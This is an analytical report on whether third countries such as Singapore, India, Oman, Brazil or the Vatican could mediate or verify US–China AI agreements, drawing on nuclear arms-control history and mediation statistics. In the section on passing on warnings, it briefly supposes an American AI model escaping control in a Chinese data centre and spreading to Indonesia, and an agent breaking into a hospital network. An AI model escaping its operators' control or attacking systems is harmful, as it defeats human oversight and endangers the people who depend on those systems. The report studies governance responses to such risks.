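Singapore practises selective alignment, which means working with different partners on different subjects. Tran argues that this is easier for Singapore than for South Korea because Singapore's strengths are in software, data centres and procedures, which are easier to redirect than a chip factory. Singapore has also become good at designing the audits and certificates that Tran believes trust in AI models depends on. Tran says industry groups have adopted Singapore's framework for governing AI, first published in 2019. This gives Singapore influence over companies and neighbouring countries, but the paper gives no example of the American or Chinese government accepting a Singaporean audit in place of its own judgement.

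According to Tran, India's strategy is to change what the negotiation is about. India promoted the phrase "AI for All" at the 2023 summit of the G20, the group of leading economies, and Tran says major powers then began to refer to development when they discussed AI. The American talk of adoption and sovereignty at New Delhi in 2026 offers some support for this. But the White House used this language to argue against global governance and for buying American technology, which shows that powerful governments can adopt a mediator's vocabulary without changing their policies.

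Tran claims only a "logic of fit" between each country's position and its behaviour, not proof that one caused the other. Even so, the paper's network theory raises a problem for India as a go-between. Tran credits India with high "betweenness", a measure of how often a country lies on the shortest path between two others. But Tran also describes rivals as still directly linked through trade, standards bodies and finance, and if the United States and China are directly linked, the shortest path between them does not pass through India. India's high score must then come from connecting other groups, such as the Quad and the G77. A direct link can become so hostile that an indirect route works better, as happened between the United States and Iran, but Tran does not show that this has happened between the United States and China on AI.

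### Access to both sides, and pressure from both

One argument for hedging is that a country with two suppliers loses less when one cuts it off, as users of Anthropic's models found in June. Hedging also gives a government contacts on both sides, without which it would have little to offer as a mediator. Each power may also treat the country better to stop it from drifting towards the other. Washington celebrated Kazakhstan's entry into Pax Silica in June 2026, partly because of Kazakhstan's minerals, and in July the Kazakh president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the founding of WAICO. Kemelova (2026), in *Experts*, reports the argument that such balancing could challenge the old logic of geopolitical rivalry.

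The argument against joining both groupings is that it gives both suppliers a means of pressure. Suppose American chips and cloud services are worth 8 points to a country and membership of WAICO is worth 1. If Washington threatens to withdraw the chips and cloud services unless the country leaves WAICO, the country does better to leave if it thinks the chance that the threat is serious is above one in eight. Even a letter that was drafted but never sent could therefore be enough to make it leave.

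No country is known to have left WAICO because of the draft. China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members in November, the same number as in August. There was no visible growth either, although the count may exclude countries that joined later. Kazakhstan is the clearest test, and it has more bargaining power than most because the United States wants its minerals. *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026) describes growing pressure on it to choose between the American and Chinese groupings, and Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* also reports that it is being asked to choose.

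A country that belongs to one grouping can still mediate in some disputes. Pakistan is a founder of WAICO and Qatar has signed the San Francisco Declaration, and both carried messages between the United States and Iran in 2026. But neither grouping deals with Iran. Members of Pax Silica have already agreed to cooperate on protecting technology, which is part of what the United States and China would be negotiating over in talks on AI.

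Hedging is more useful for hosting researchers and passing on information than for verifying agreements. Singapore can host American and Chinese researchers without offending either government, and India can pass on what it hears from China at BRICS meetings. Verification would expose both countries to much more pressure. If Indian inspectors found that an American company had broken an agreement, their government would have to announce it while relying on American chips for nearly all its AI computing. Indian officials would have future chip shipments in mind even if the United States made no threat.

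## Direct talks between the United States and China, and proposals for a third party

The United States and China have discussed AI directly, without a mediator. Their officials held the first formal talks on the subject in Geneva in May 2024, and the two governments did not take it up again until 2026. A country that wants to mediate therefore has to do something for them that they can't easily do themselves.

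### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two delegations came to Geneva with different aims. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a smaller mismatch, because China's science and industry ministries took part in a supporting role. By its account, China treated the dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

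Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judges the results modest. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its policy depend on the other's. Diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

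The statement covers the decision itself, but not software that warns a president of incoming missiles or recommends a response. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy consider a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and want the two sides to look for red lines that both could accept. The two governments soon had no official channel for doing so. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva talks and the State Department post behind them both ended with the change of American administration.

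### The meetings of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander regard this as the turning point for people who wanted to restart the talks. In May Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, China's foreign ministry confirmed (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*).

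| Meeting | What the governments announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | A government dialogue on AI | Its agenda and members |
| September, New York | A first AI discussion, held within the trade talks | What, if anything, it settled |
| Late September, Washington | Further rounds of dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident and who answers the call |
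| 19 November, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions, on the American account | How either side would apply this |

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the New York discussion, according to China's commerce ministry. The incident channel, which the leaders approved days later, is the most concrete result so far. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical sentences about it from the White House and China's State Council, except that the American version has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". The two armed forces also promised a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

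A week before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the United States and China would use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government appears to have published results from the talks they had planned for November.

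The main source for the Shenzhen understanding on military AI is Bessent's account. In an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then spoke of "major military actions", a much narrower promise. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi in more general terms, asking both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The understanding also did not help the majority at the Geneva weapons conference, where the American delegation spent the same week resisting binding rules.

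The dispute over chips continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to chips, including through data centres abroad that rent out computing power. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the dispute as unresolved. The AI talks continued despite this, but further conflict over chips could still end the discussion of safety, because Bessent and He handle both AI and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander had advised both governments to discuss AI risks separately from export controls.

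### A venue, and somebody to keep the files

The United States and China have both accepted outside hosts. Switzerland hosted their AI talks in 2024, and Malaysia, a developing country, hosted trade talks between Scott Bessent and He Lifeng in October 2025. Both governments still refer to the "Kuala Lumpur" arrangement that came out of the trade talks, but there is no sign that Malaysia shaped its terms.

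The United States and China did not use a third country for their main AI meetings in 2026. Their presidents exchange state visits, so the two countries have little need for a neutral place to meet. They might need one again if relations broke down, as the United States and Iran needed Oman.

A host could also provide continuity. When the American administration changed in 2025, the Geneva channel disappeared and the next officials had to begin again. A small permanent office in a third country could keep the papers, contacts and any definitions both sides had accepted. The office could not make a new president use them, and neither power has asked for one.

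### Passing on warnings

The United States and China have chosen a direct line for AI incidents. This is sensible because an AI agent can break into thousands of computers in the time a third government would take to relay a message. But the direct line leaves out other countries. If an American model escaped control in a Chinese data centre and then spread to Indonesia, the Indonesian government would learn of it only if the United States or China chose to tell it.

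A state with no frontier AI could reasonably ask for a notification rule like the one for nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments agreed on a convention under which a country whose radioactive release may affect other countries must promptly notify them, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The weak point of a similar rule for AI would be that the country where an accident happened would first judge whether it was serious enough to report. Washington and Beijing have shown no interest in sharing their alerts more widely.

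An outsider could also make a warning more believable. Suppose an agent built in China breaks into an American hospital network, and American officials put the chance that this was deliberate at 20%. Beijing uses the channel to call it an accident. It would say the same if it had ordered the attack, so the estimate stays at 20%. Now suppose an outside examiner, who reaches the right conclusion nine times in ten, studies the developer's logs. The estimate would fall to about 3% if the examiner reported an accident and rise to 69% if the examiner reported a deliberate attack.

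The gain depends on the developer handing over genuine logs. A guilty government would forge or withhold them, but an innocent one might also withhold them to protect a company's methods. The eight non-aligned states faced the same difficulty in 1962, when a country that refused to admit inspectors could have been hiding either a test or a missile base.

### Common tests and a place to run them

Demand for common tests is greater. Bessent's wish to compare testing methods suggests that Washington sees some use in them, and the Chinese researcher Xiao Qian argues for practical cooperation on safety alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Neither Bessent nor Xiao has asked a third party to write the tests.

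Government institutes from ten founding members, including Kenya and Singapore, formed an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 and have since run joint testing exercises. But the network left out China, which MacCarthy and Schonander regret. Beijing would see a draft from the network as the work of a group it was not invited to join. Kenya might do better to take the same methods to a body that already includes both the United States and China, such as the AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization. That route would be slow, since an international standard commonly takes about three years to write and frontier models change every few months.

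A neutral testing site would go further. Each developer would bring its model to a secure laboratory in a third country, where staff would run agreed tests and report only the results. Neither power has asked for this, and American policy has been to restrict access. After easing the export controls of June 2026, the US government still limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July. Anthropic had also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and none of the 150 organisations in the company's programme for fixing the flaws that the model finds was Chinese. A laboratory in Nairobi or Brasília would first have to persuade the US government to let the model leave the country.

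Such a laboratory would also know more about Chinese models than American ones at first. It could freely test the many models that Chinese companies publish, but it would need permission to test most American ones. Its early reports would therefore probably describe more faults in Chinese models, and Beijing could take that for bias. The problem would be smaller if Beijing stopped publishing its best models, but then the laboratory would know little about either side.

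### A ruling on disputes

Neither power wants an arbiter. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China speaks more warmly of international bodies, but in 2016 it rejected a tribunal's ruling in favour of the Philippines over the South China Sea. The United States similarly rejected the International Court of Justice's ruling in favour of Nicaragua in the 1980s. In both cases a developing country won a ruling against a great power but could not enforce it.

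### The Vatican

The argument for the Vatican as mediator draws on the Beagle Channel dispute between Argentina and Chile. In 1977 a court acting for the British Crown awarded three islands near the channel to Chile. Argentina rejected the ruling and came close to invading in December 1978. Pope John Paul II then sent a cardinal to mediate, and the two governments signed a treaty in 1984, after Argentina's military rulers had fallen. The mediation helped because each government could say it was conceding to the pope rather than to the other side.

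A papal envoy could carry proposals between Washington and Beijing in the same way. The Vatican is discreet, sells no chips and buys few, and Pope Leo XIV has made AI a theme of his papacy. But Argentina and Chile, between which the Vatican mediated, were both Catholic countries. The Holy See recognises Taiwan and has no diplomatic relations with Beijing. The Chinese government negotiates with it over the appointment of bishops but otherwise distrusts it. Leo is also the first pope born in the United States. He would find it hard to get a hearing from the Chinese leadership, and the Vatican has no laboratory to do its own research.

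### Certifying countries

Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed a standards body, the International AI Organization, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It would examine whether each country regulates its AI companies properly, much as the UN's civil aviation agency audits how governments oversee airlines. Countries would then pass laws banning imports of products containing AI from places that had failed the examination, and exports of chips and other AI inputs to those places.

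The plan avoids sending foreign inspectors into every company, since each government polices its own. It would also give a developing country a clear task, supplying auditors and voting on the standards. Its main weakness is that it relies on the largest markets to enforce the bans. If the United States and China both stayed out, the remaining countries would have to refuse American and Chinese AI, and few of them could run their banks or ministries without it. The plan also leaves out military systems.

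### A coalition of middle powers

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues, proposes that middle powers put pressure on the superpowers instead of carrying messages between them. They would form a treaty whose members gave up the most dangerous AI research and restricted trade with countries that continued it. As more countries joined, the rest would lose more by staying out, until even a superpower found it better to join.

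Some middle powers have the means to apply pressure. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make most of the memory. But the Netherlands and South Korea both belong to Pax Silica, and the first members of a coalition would face American retaliation before it had enough members to deter it. A country that joined would also give up its role as mediator, because it would be threatening both sides.

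Most developing countries control nothing comparable, and the Democratic Republic of Congo has not offered to use its cobalt in this way.

### Proposals from and for developing countries

Few published plans give a developing country the central role. Tran's idea that India or Singapore could certify models for both powers comes closest, but it requires access to closed models, which Washington has been restricting. Guilherme Schneider wants Brazil to be a bridge, but not between the United States and China.

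Costa Rica's proposal for shared terms and incident reports is more modest and fits the direct talks better. The two powers have promised to warn each other of incidents without defining what an incident is. Before the September talks, the analyst Paul Triolo expected the two sides to start with basic terms such as the definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. If Costa Rica supplied a definition, neither side would have to adopt the other's. But American and Chinese officials could quickly write one themselves if they wanted to, and if they don't want to, a better draft would not help much.

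### Do the two powers need anyone else?

MacCarthy and Schonander give the strongest reasons for keeping the talks between the two governments. They want "parallel" action, a term from the China scholar Matt Sheehan, in which each government adopts the safety measures it thinks useful and tells the other what it has learned. Neither would give anything up in exchange, so there would be no bargain for a mediator to broker or promise for a verifier to check. Other countries might join later, as long as the forum did not try to regulate. Outsiders also complicate talks because they may leak what is said and they bring requests of their own, for chips or money.

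This is convincing for measures that benefit a country whatever its rival does, such as keeping terrorists away from its models or keeping a machine from launching its missiles. It is less convincing for holding back a stronger model, because a country that does so alone may fall behind. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the dialogue to aim for agreements that would limit China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. MacCarthy and Schonander think this goal is too ambitious. If such an agreement ever became possible, each side would want proof that the other was keeping it.

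The best argument for a third party is that inspectors from a third country might be easier to admit than inspectors from a rival. An inspector who sees enough of a training run to catch cheating may also see how the models are built. Bessent calls Chinese models "dangerous" and wants American laboratories to keep their lead, so he seems very unlikely to let Chinese engineers into one.

The history of nuclear arms control gives this argument mixed support. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. They checked what left each plant without any third country taking part, so distrust alone did not create a need for outsiders. But inspectors learn little about how to build a missile by measuring it, while measurements of a warhead can reveal its design.

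From 1996 to 2002, the United States and Russia worked with a third party, the International Atomic Energy Agency, on instruments for checking warhead material. The instruments would measure plutonium behind a barrier and show the inspector only a red or a green light. The engineers built working prototypes, but the governments never put the system into use.

In 1991, Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency through which they inspect each other's nuclear plants, with the International Atomic Energy Agency checking as well. At its enrichment plant in Resende, Brazil has hidden parts of its centrifuges behind panels while inspectors measure the uranium going in and out. Brazil therefore has experience admitting inspectors while protecting secret technology, which is less common among potential mediators than goodwill. That experience would be useful to the United States and China if they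 wanted a limit on AI and each needed proof that the other was complying. As of early December 2026, neither was known to have proposed such a limit to the other.

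## What the cases show about whether mediation changed outcomes

In 2026 the United States and China set up a channel for AI incidents without a mediator. In 2010 Brazil and Turkey mediated between the United States and Iran, and the United States rejected the result. Comparing such cases is a poor test of whether mediation works, because governments decide when to admit a mediator and mediators decide which disputes to enter. Disputes with a mediator therefore differ from the rest before any talks begin, and this selection effect distorts the comparison.

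### Why success rates mislead

In a hypothetical set of 200 disputes, half are easy to settle and half are hard. Without a mediator, 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones end in agreement. A mediator raises both figures by ten percentage points. Governments settle most of the easy disputes by themselves and ask for a mediator mainly in the hard ones.

| | With a mediator | Settled | Without a mediator | Settled |
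|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy disputes | 10 | 9 (90%) | 90 | 72 (80%) |
| Hard disputes | 90 | 27 (30%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| All disputes | 100 | 36 (36%) | 100 | 74 (74%) |

In this example, mediated disputes settle 36% of the time and the others 74%, even though a mediator would raise the chance of settlement in every dispute by ten percentage points. Comparing settlement rates can also exaggerate the benefit. If mediators instead took 90 of the easy disputes and 10 of the hard ones, 84% of their cases would settle, compared with 26% of the rest, and the ten-point benefit would look like 58 points.

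Scholars disagree about whether mediators get the harder cases or the easier ones. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (Menninga 2024) holds that they get the hardest, those the two sides could not resolve alone. *Politics by Means Other than War* (Beardsley 2006) finds that mediation tends to happen when the obstacles to a bargain are already manageable, or when somebody has an ulterior motive for talking. Conditions already favored the peace that Egypt and Israel agreed on at Camp David in 1978, which many people credit to President Carter. Five wars had taught the two countries how much war harmed them, Egypt's president had visited Jerusalem the year before, and both leaders wanted success to be possible before they risked a summit with the Americans. In Congo's civil war of 1998 to 2002, every mediator before South Africa failed, but the war involved seven states and several rebel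 groups, so those failures are poor evidence about the mediators' ability.

Both kinds of selection probably occur. Rohner (2022), in *Mediation, Military and Money*, a survey of the research, cites findings that the sides in civil wars accept mediation mainly when the fighting is most intense, while potential mediators prefer conflicts they expect to settle. Economists often get around such problems by finding a factor, such as the weather, that affects who receives a treatment but doesn't otherwise affect the result. No such factor is readily available for mediation, because every step is a political choice. Rohner concludes that a causal effect has been hard to establish.

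### What the statistical studies find

Mediators who know more appear much more likely to succeed. In 2008 the political scientist Burcu Savun gauged how much mediators were likely to know by their embassies in the disputants' countries and their trade and alliances with those countries. Savun's model estimated both whether mediation happens and whether it succeeds. Fey and Ramsay give the predicted chances of success as 1.4% for a mediator with no information, 6% with a little, 18% with a medium amount and 40% with a lot.

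These figures are less reliable than they look. According to *When Does Third Party Mediation Work?* (Bonaudo, 2021), Savun's study covers 67 episodes, which is few for such precise estimates. Embassies, trade and alliances also give a country leverage, not just knowledge, so part of the estimated effect of knowledge is probably due to leverage.

Fey and Ramsay compared mediators who only carried messages with other kinds of third-party involvement in 688 disputes between 1937 and 1984. Carrying messages had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended, while the other kinds of involvement helped. Fey and Ramsay also describe an experiment by Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues, in which 212 students played out a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Only mediators who could offer rewards and penalties improved the players' results and shortened the crisis. But mediators who only relayed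 messages still made agreement more frequent, which is more than Fey and Ramsay's theory would predict.

Beardsley's dissertation estimates the overall effect of mediation using two datasets of international disputes. For a dispute with a 30% chance of ending in a formal agreement, the preferred models imply that mediation would raise the chance to 72% in one dataset and 74% in the other. In the second dataset, however, a simpler model that does not estimate the choice of mediation jointly with the outcome implies only 43%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how the analyst accounts for which disputes are mediated. The unmeasured factors that attracted mediators in that dataset also made agreement less likely, which on this point fits Menninga's account better than Beardsley's.

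Studies disagree about whether bias helps a mediator. Savun found that success rose with the mediator's bias, while Robert Rauchhaus, using the 688 disputes, found that impartial mediators generally did better. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, suggests why biased mediators might look more effective than they are. Impartial mediators would be more likely to resolve a dispute, but they seldom step in because they have less at stake. If that is right, studies that compare only the mediators who did step in include few of those most likely to succeed. Beber's evidence that bias is a handicap is qualitative, so it doesn't provide a better estimate of the effect.

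Menninga's solution is to combine mediators with opposing biases. Almost half of the civil war mediation efforts between 1989 and 2005 had more than one mediator, and agreement was more likely when the team included a mediator friendly to each side. This held only for small teams. Larger ones risk sending mixed messages and let the parties choose the forum they prefer. For the United States and China, the finding suggests that a pair such as Singapore and Pakistan would be better than either alone, though evidence from civil wars is a weak basis for advice on AI.

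Selection may also explain some of the poor record of small and weak states as mediators, because parties that want to stall have reason to choose them. Beardsley (2009), in *Intervention Without Leverage*, studied lower-level conflicts within states and found that mediators without leverage are more likely when one side has strong reasons to stall, for instance because the balance of power is shifting. The article's example is the ceasefire in Sri Lanka that Norway brokered in 2002. A government that wants time can accept a weak mediator at little risk, since the mediator cannot punish it for stalling. The American delegation in Geneva used the non-aligned states' memorandum in a similar way in 1962.

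Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels argue in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* that diplomats who know the country, the combatants and local civil society well are more effective. This result is more encouraging for small states that invest in expertise, because such knowledge costs much less than an aid budget or an army.

### How far war resembles arms control

Almost all of these studies are about wars and violent crises, where the obstacle to a settlement is often different. In the standard account, which Rohner sets out, both sides would be better off settling, but they fight because they disagree about who would win. Suppose a war over a prize of 100 would cost each side 10. One side puts its chance of winning at 70%, so it wants at least 60. The other puts that chance at 40% and will give up no more than 50, so no division satisfies both. A mediator could make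 a deal possible by bringing the two estimates to within 20 points of each other.

Rivals who negotiate over weapons usually worry more about cheating than about misjudging each other's strength. Rohner treats cheating as a separate problem, which peacekeeping troops and security guarantees can ease by making a surprise attack less rewarding. In arms control, verification serves this purpose. Evidence that mediators help by supplying information about strength therefore applies only partly to an AI agreement.

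Wars also put more pressure on governments to settle than arms races or AI races do. Fighting kills people every day, whereas two governments can accept the cost of an arms race for decades, and an AI race earns money for the companies in it. Success is also harder to recognise with a promise to disarm, which may take a generation to judge, than with a ceasefire, which holds or fails within weeks. The Iranian case is closest to the disputes in the datasets because the threat of war was always present, and the UN panel on AI is probably the furthest.

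### The eight cases compared

A single case has no control group, so the best substitute is to compare what the powers proposed before and after other states intervened, and to look for documents in which officials gave their reasons. The judgements in the table rest on this evidence, which is good for the Non-Proliferation Treaty but thin for the recent AI cases. The Iranian case has two rows because Brazil and Turkey mediated very differently from Oman.

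| Case | Role of third states | Access to both sides | Independent information | Leverage | Agreement reached | Effect on the text | Effect on the powers' conduct | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1954–63 | Drafters | Yes, but not to the three-power talks | Some, from Swedish instruments | Public opinion | Partial ban | Little | None shown | Direct talks after the Cuban crisis |
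| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1965–2026 | Parties, sometimes drafters | Yes | Hardly needed | Consent to the treaty | Treaty, permanent extension, thirteen steps | Large | Little on arsenals | Allies' demands and the powers' own plans |
| Six-Nation Initiative, 1984–89 | Would-be verifiers | By letter and appeal | Strong seismic skills | Very little | None with the six | None | Perhaps a longer Soviet test halt | Gorbachev's own aims |
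| Iran, 2010 | Drafters (Brazil, Turkey) | Yes | Little | Two Security Council votes | Tehran Declaration, without the US | Large, but the US rejected it | None | US commitment to sanctions |
| Iran, 2011–13 | Host and messenger (Oman) | Yes | Little | Little | Interim nuclear deal | Little | Probably an earlier deal | Rouhani's election and a softer US position |
| Autonomous weapons, 2013–26 | Mostly parties; Peru as drafter | Yes | Little | Threat of a treaty elsewhere | Mandate to "elaborate" an instrument | Some | None shown | Russian and US refusal of binding rules |
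| UN AI panel and dialogue, 2024–26 | Drafters and chairs | Yes, though the US later objected | Published research only | Votes | A panel and a yearly dialogue | Large | None shown | Governments had promised both in 2024 |
| India and Singapore, 2025–26 | Hosts and drafters | Yes, but closer to the US | Some technical skill | India's market | Voluntary declaration; research agenda | Some | None shown | The texts required nothing of either power |
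| US–China AI talks, 2024–26 | Occasional hosts | Yes | None used | None used | Incident channel; statements on human control | None | None | The powers could talk directly |

### Changed texts, unchanged conduct

Third states changed the texts of agreements more often than they changed the powers' behavior. The clearest case is the disarmament article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The powers accepted it to win support for the treaty, but there is little sign that it led to the later cuts in their arsenals.

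The texts changed when the major powers needed other countries' signatures, as in 1968, or when the text required very little of them, as in the UN negotiations of 2025. The powers refused wording that would have restricted them quickly, as with inspections in 1962 and a protocol on autonomous weapons in 2026.

Oman is the main exception where mediation affected what governments did, because its channel probably led to an earlier deal under which Iran limited its enrichment. Pakistan is another, since the truces it arranged in 2026 interrupted a war, though the June agreement held for only three weeks. Both mediators handled urgent disputes between governments that had little direct contact. Washington and Beijing already talk about AI, so a go-between can add less.

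Oman achieved more than the six nations, which had much better technical information. This seems to be weak evidence against the finding that informed mediators do best. Oman had diplomatic and commercial ties with both governments, so it would not count as uninformed on Savun's measure. And the six nations never got to use their skills, because the United States would not stop testing.

Selection also affects the nuclear comparison. Washington and Moscow were able to negotiate their main limits on long-range missiles, in 1972 and 1991, without a mediator because both wanted those limits. The non-aligned states were most active on questions where at least one power would not change its position, such as a complete test ban. A simple tally of agreements would therefore make mediation look worse than direct talks because mediators tended to work on harder questions, as in the invented example.

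A failed effort may also have been worth making. Suppose the memorandum of 1962 raised the chance of a complete test ban from 5% to 10%. That would have been a valuable contribution, even though a ban would still have been very unlikely. No historian could detect an effect that small in one case. The eight cases are good evidence against large effects on the powers' conduct, but they cannot rule out small ones.

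### Private developers, speed and concealment

In the Cold War cases, governments owned the weapons and ran the tests, so a government that signed an agreement could also carry it out. Companies build most frontier AI, so a mediator who persuaded Washington would still depend on several firms whose engineers and data centres the agreement covered. Governments can compel those firms, as the American export controls of June 2026 showed, so the difference is one of degree. Company involvement may even help, because an AI company could admit outside inspectors before its government had signed anything, much as a private environmental group got seismometers into Kazakhstan when six governments could not.

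The slowness of mediation is a more serious problem. Nine years passed between Nehru's appeal and the partial test ban, and more than two and a half between the five principles of 1965 and the final text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The balance between American and Chinese models could change several times during talks of that length. The Iranian fuel swap lost much of its value within seven months for a similar reason. Delays are worst for mediators who draft terms, because the terms go out of date. A channel like Oman's stays useful longer, since the two sides can use it to discuss whatever the problem has become.

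Training runs are also easier to hide than nuclear tests, so a third state would have less independent knowledge of AI than Sweden had of nuclear tests. Such knowledge is the factor most often linked to success in the statistics.

Concealment could nevertheless increase the demand for outside inspectors. From the 1960s the superpowers could count each other's missile silos by satellite, so they had little need for a third country's help. The United States and China cannot monitor each other's training runs that way. If they ever agreed on limits, they might therefore want a verifier from another country more than the nuclear record suggests, though without their permission that verifier might also learn less than the record suggests.
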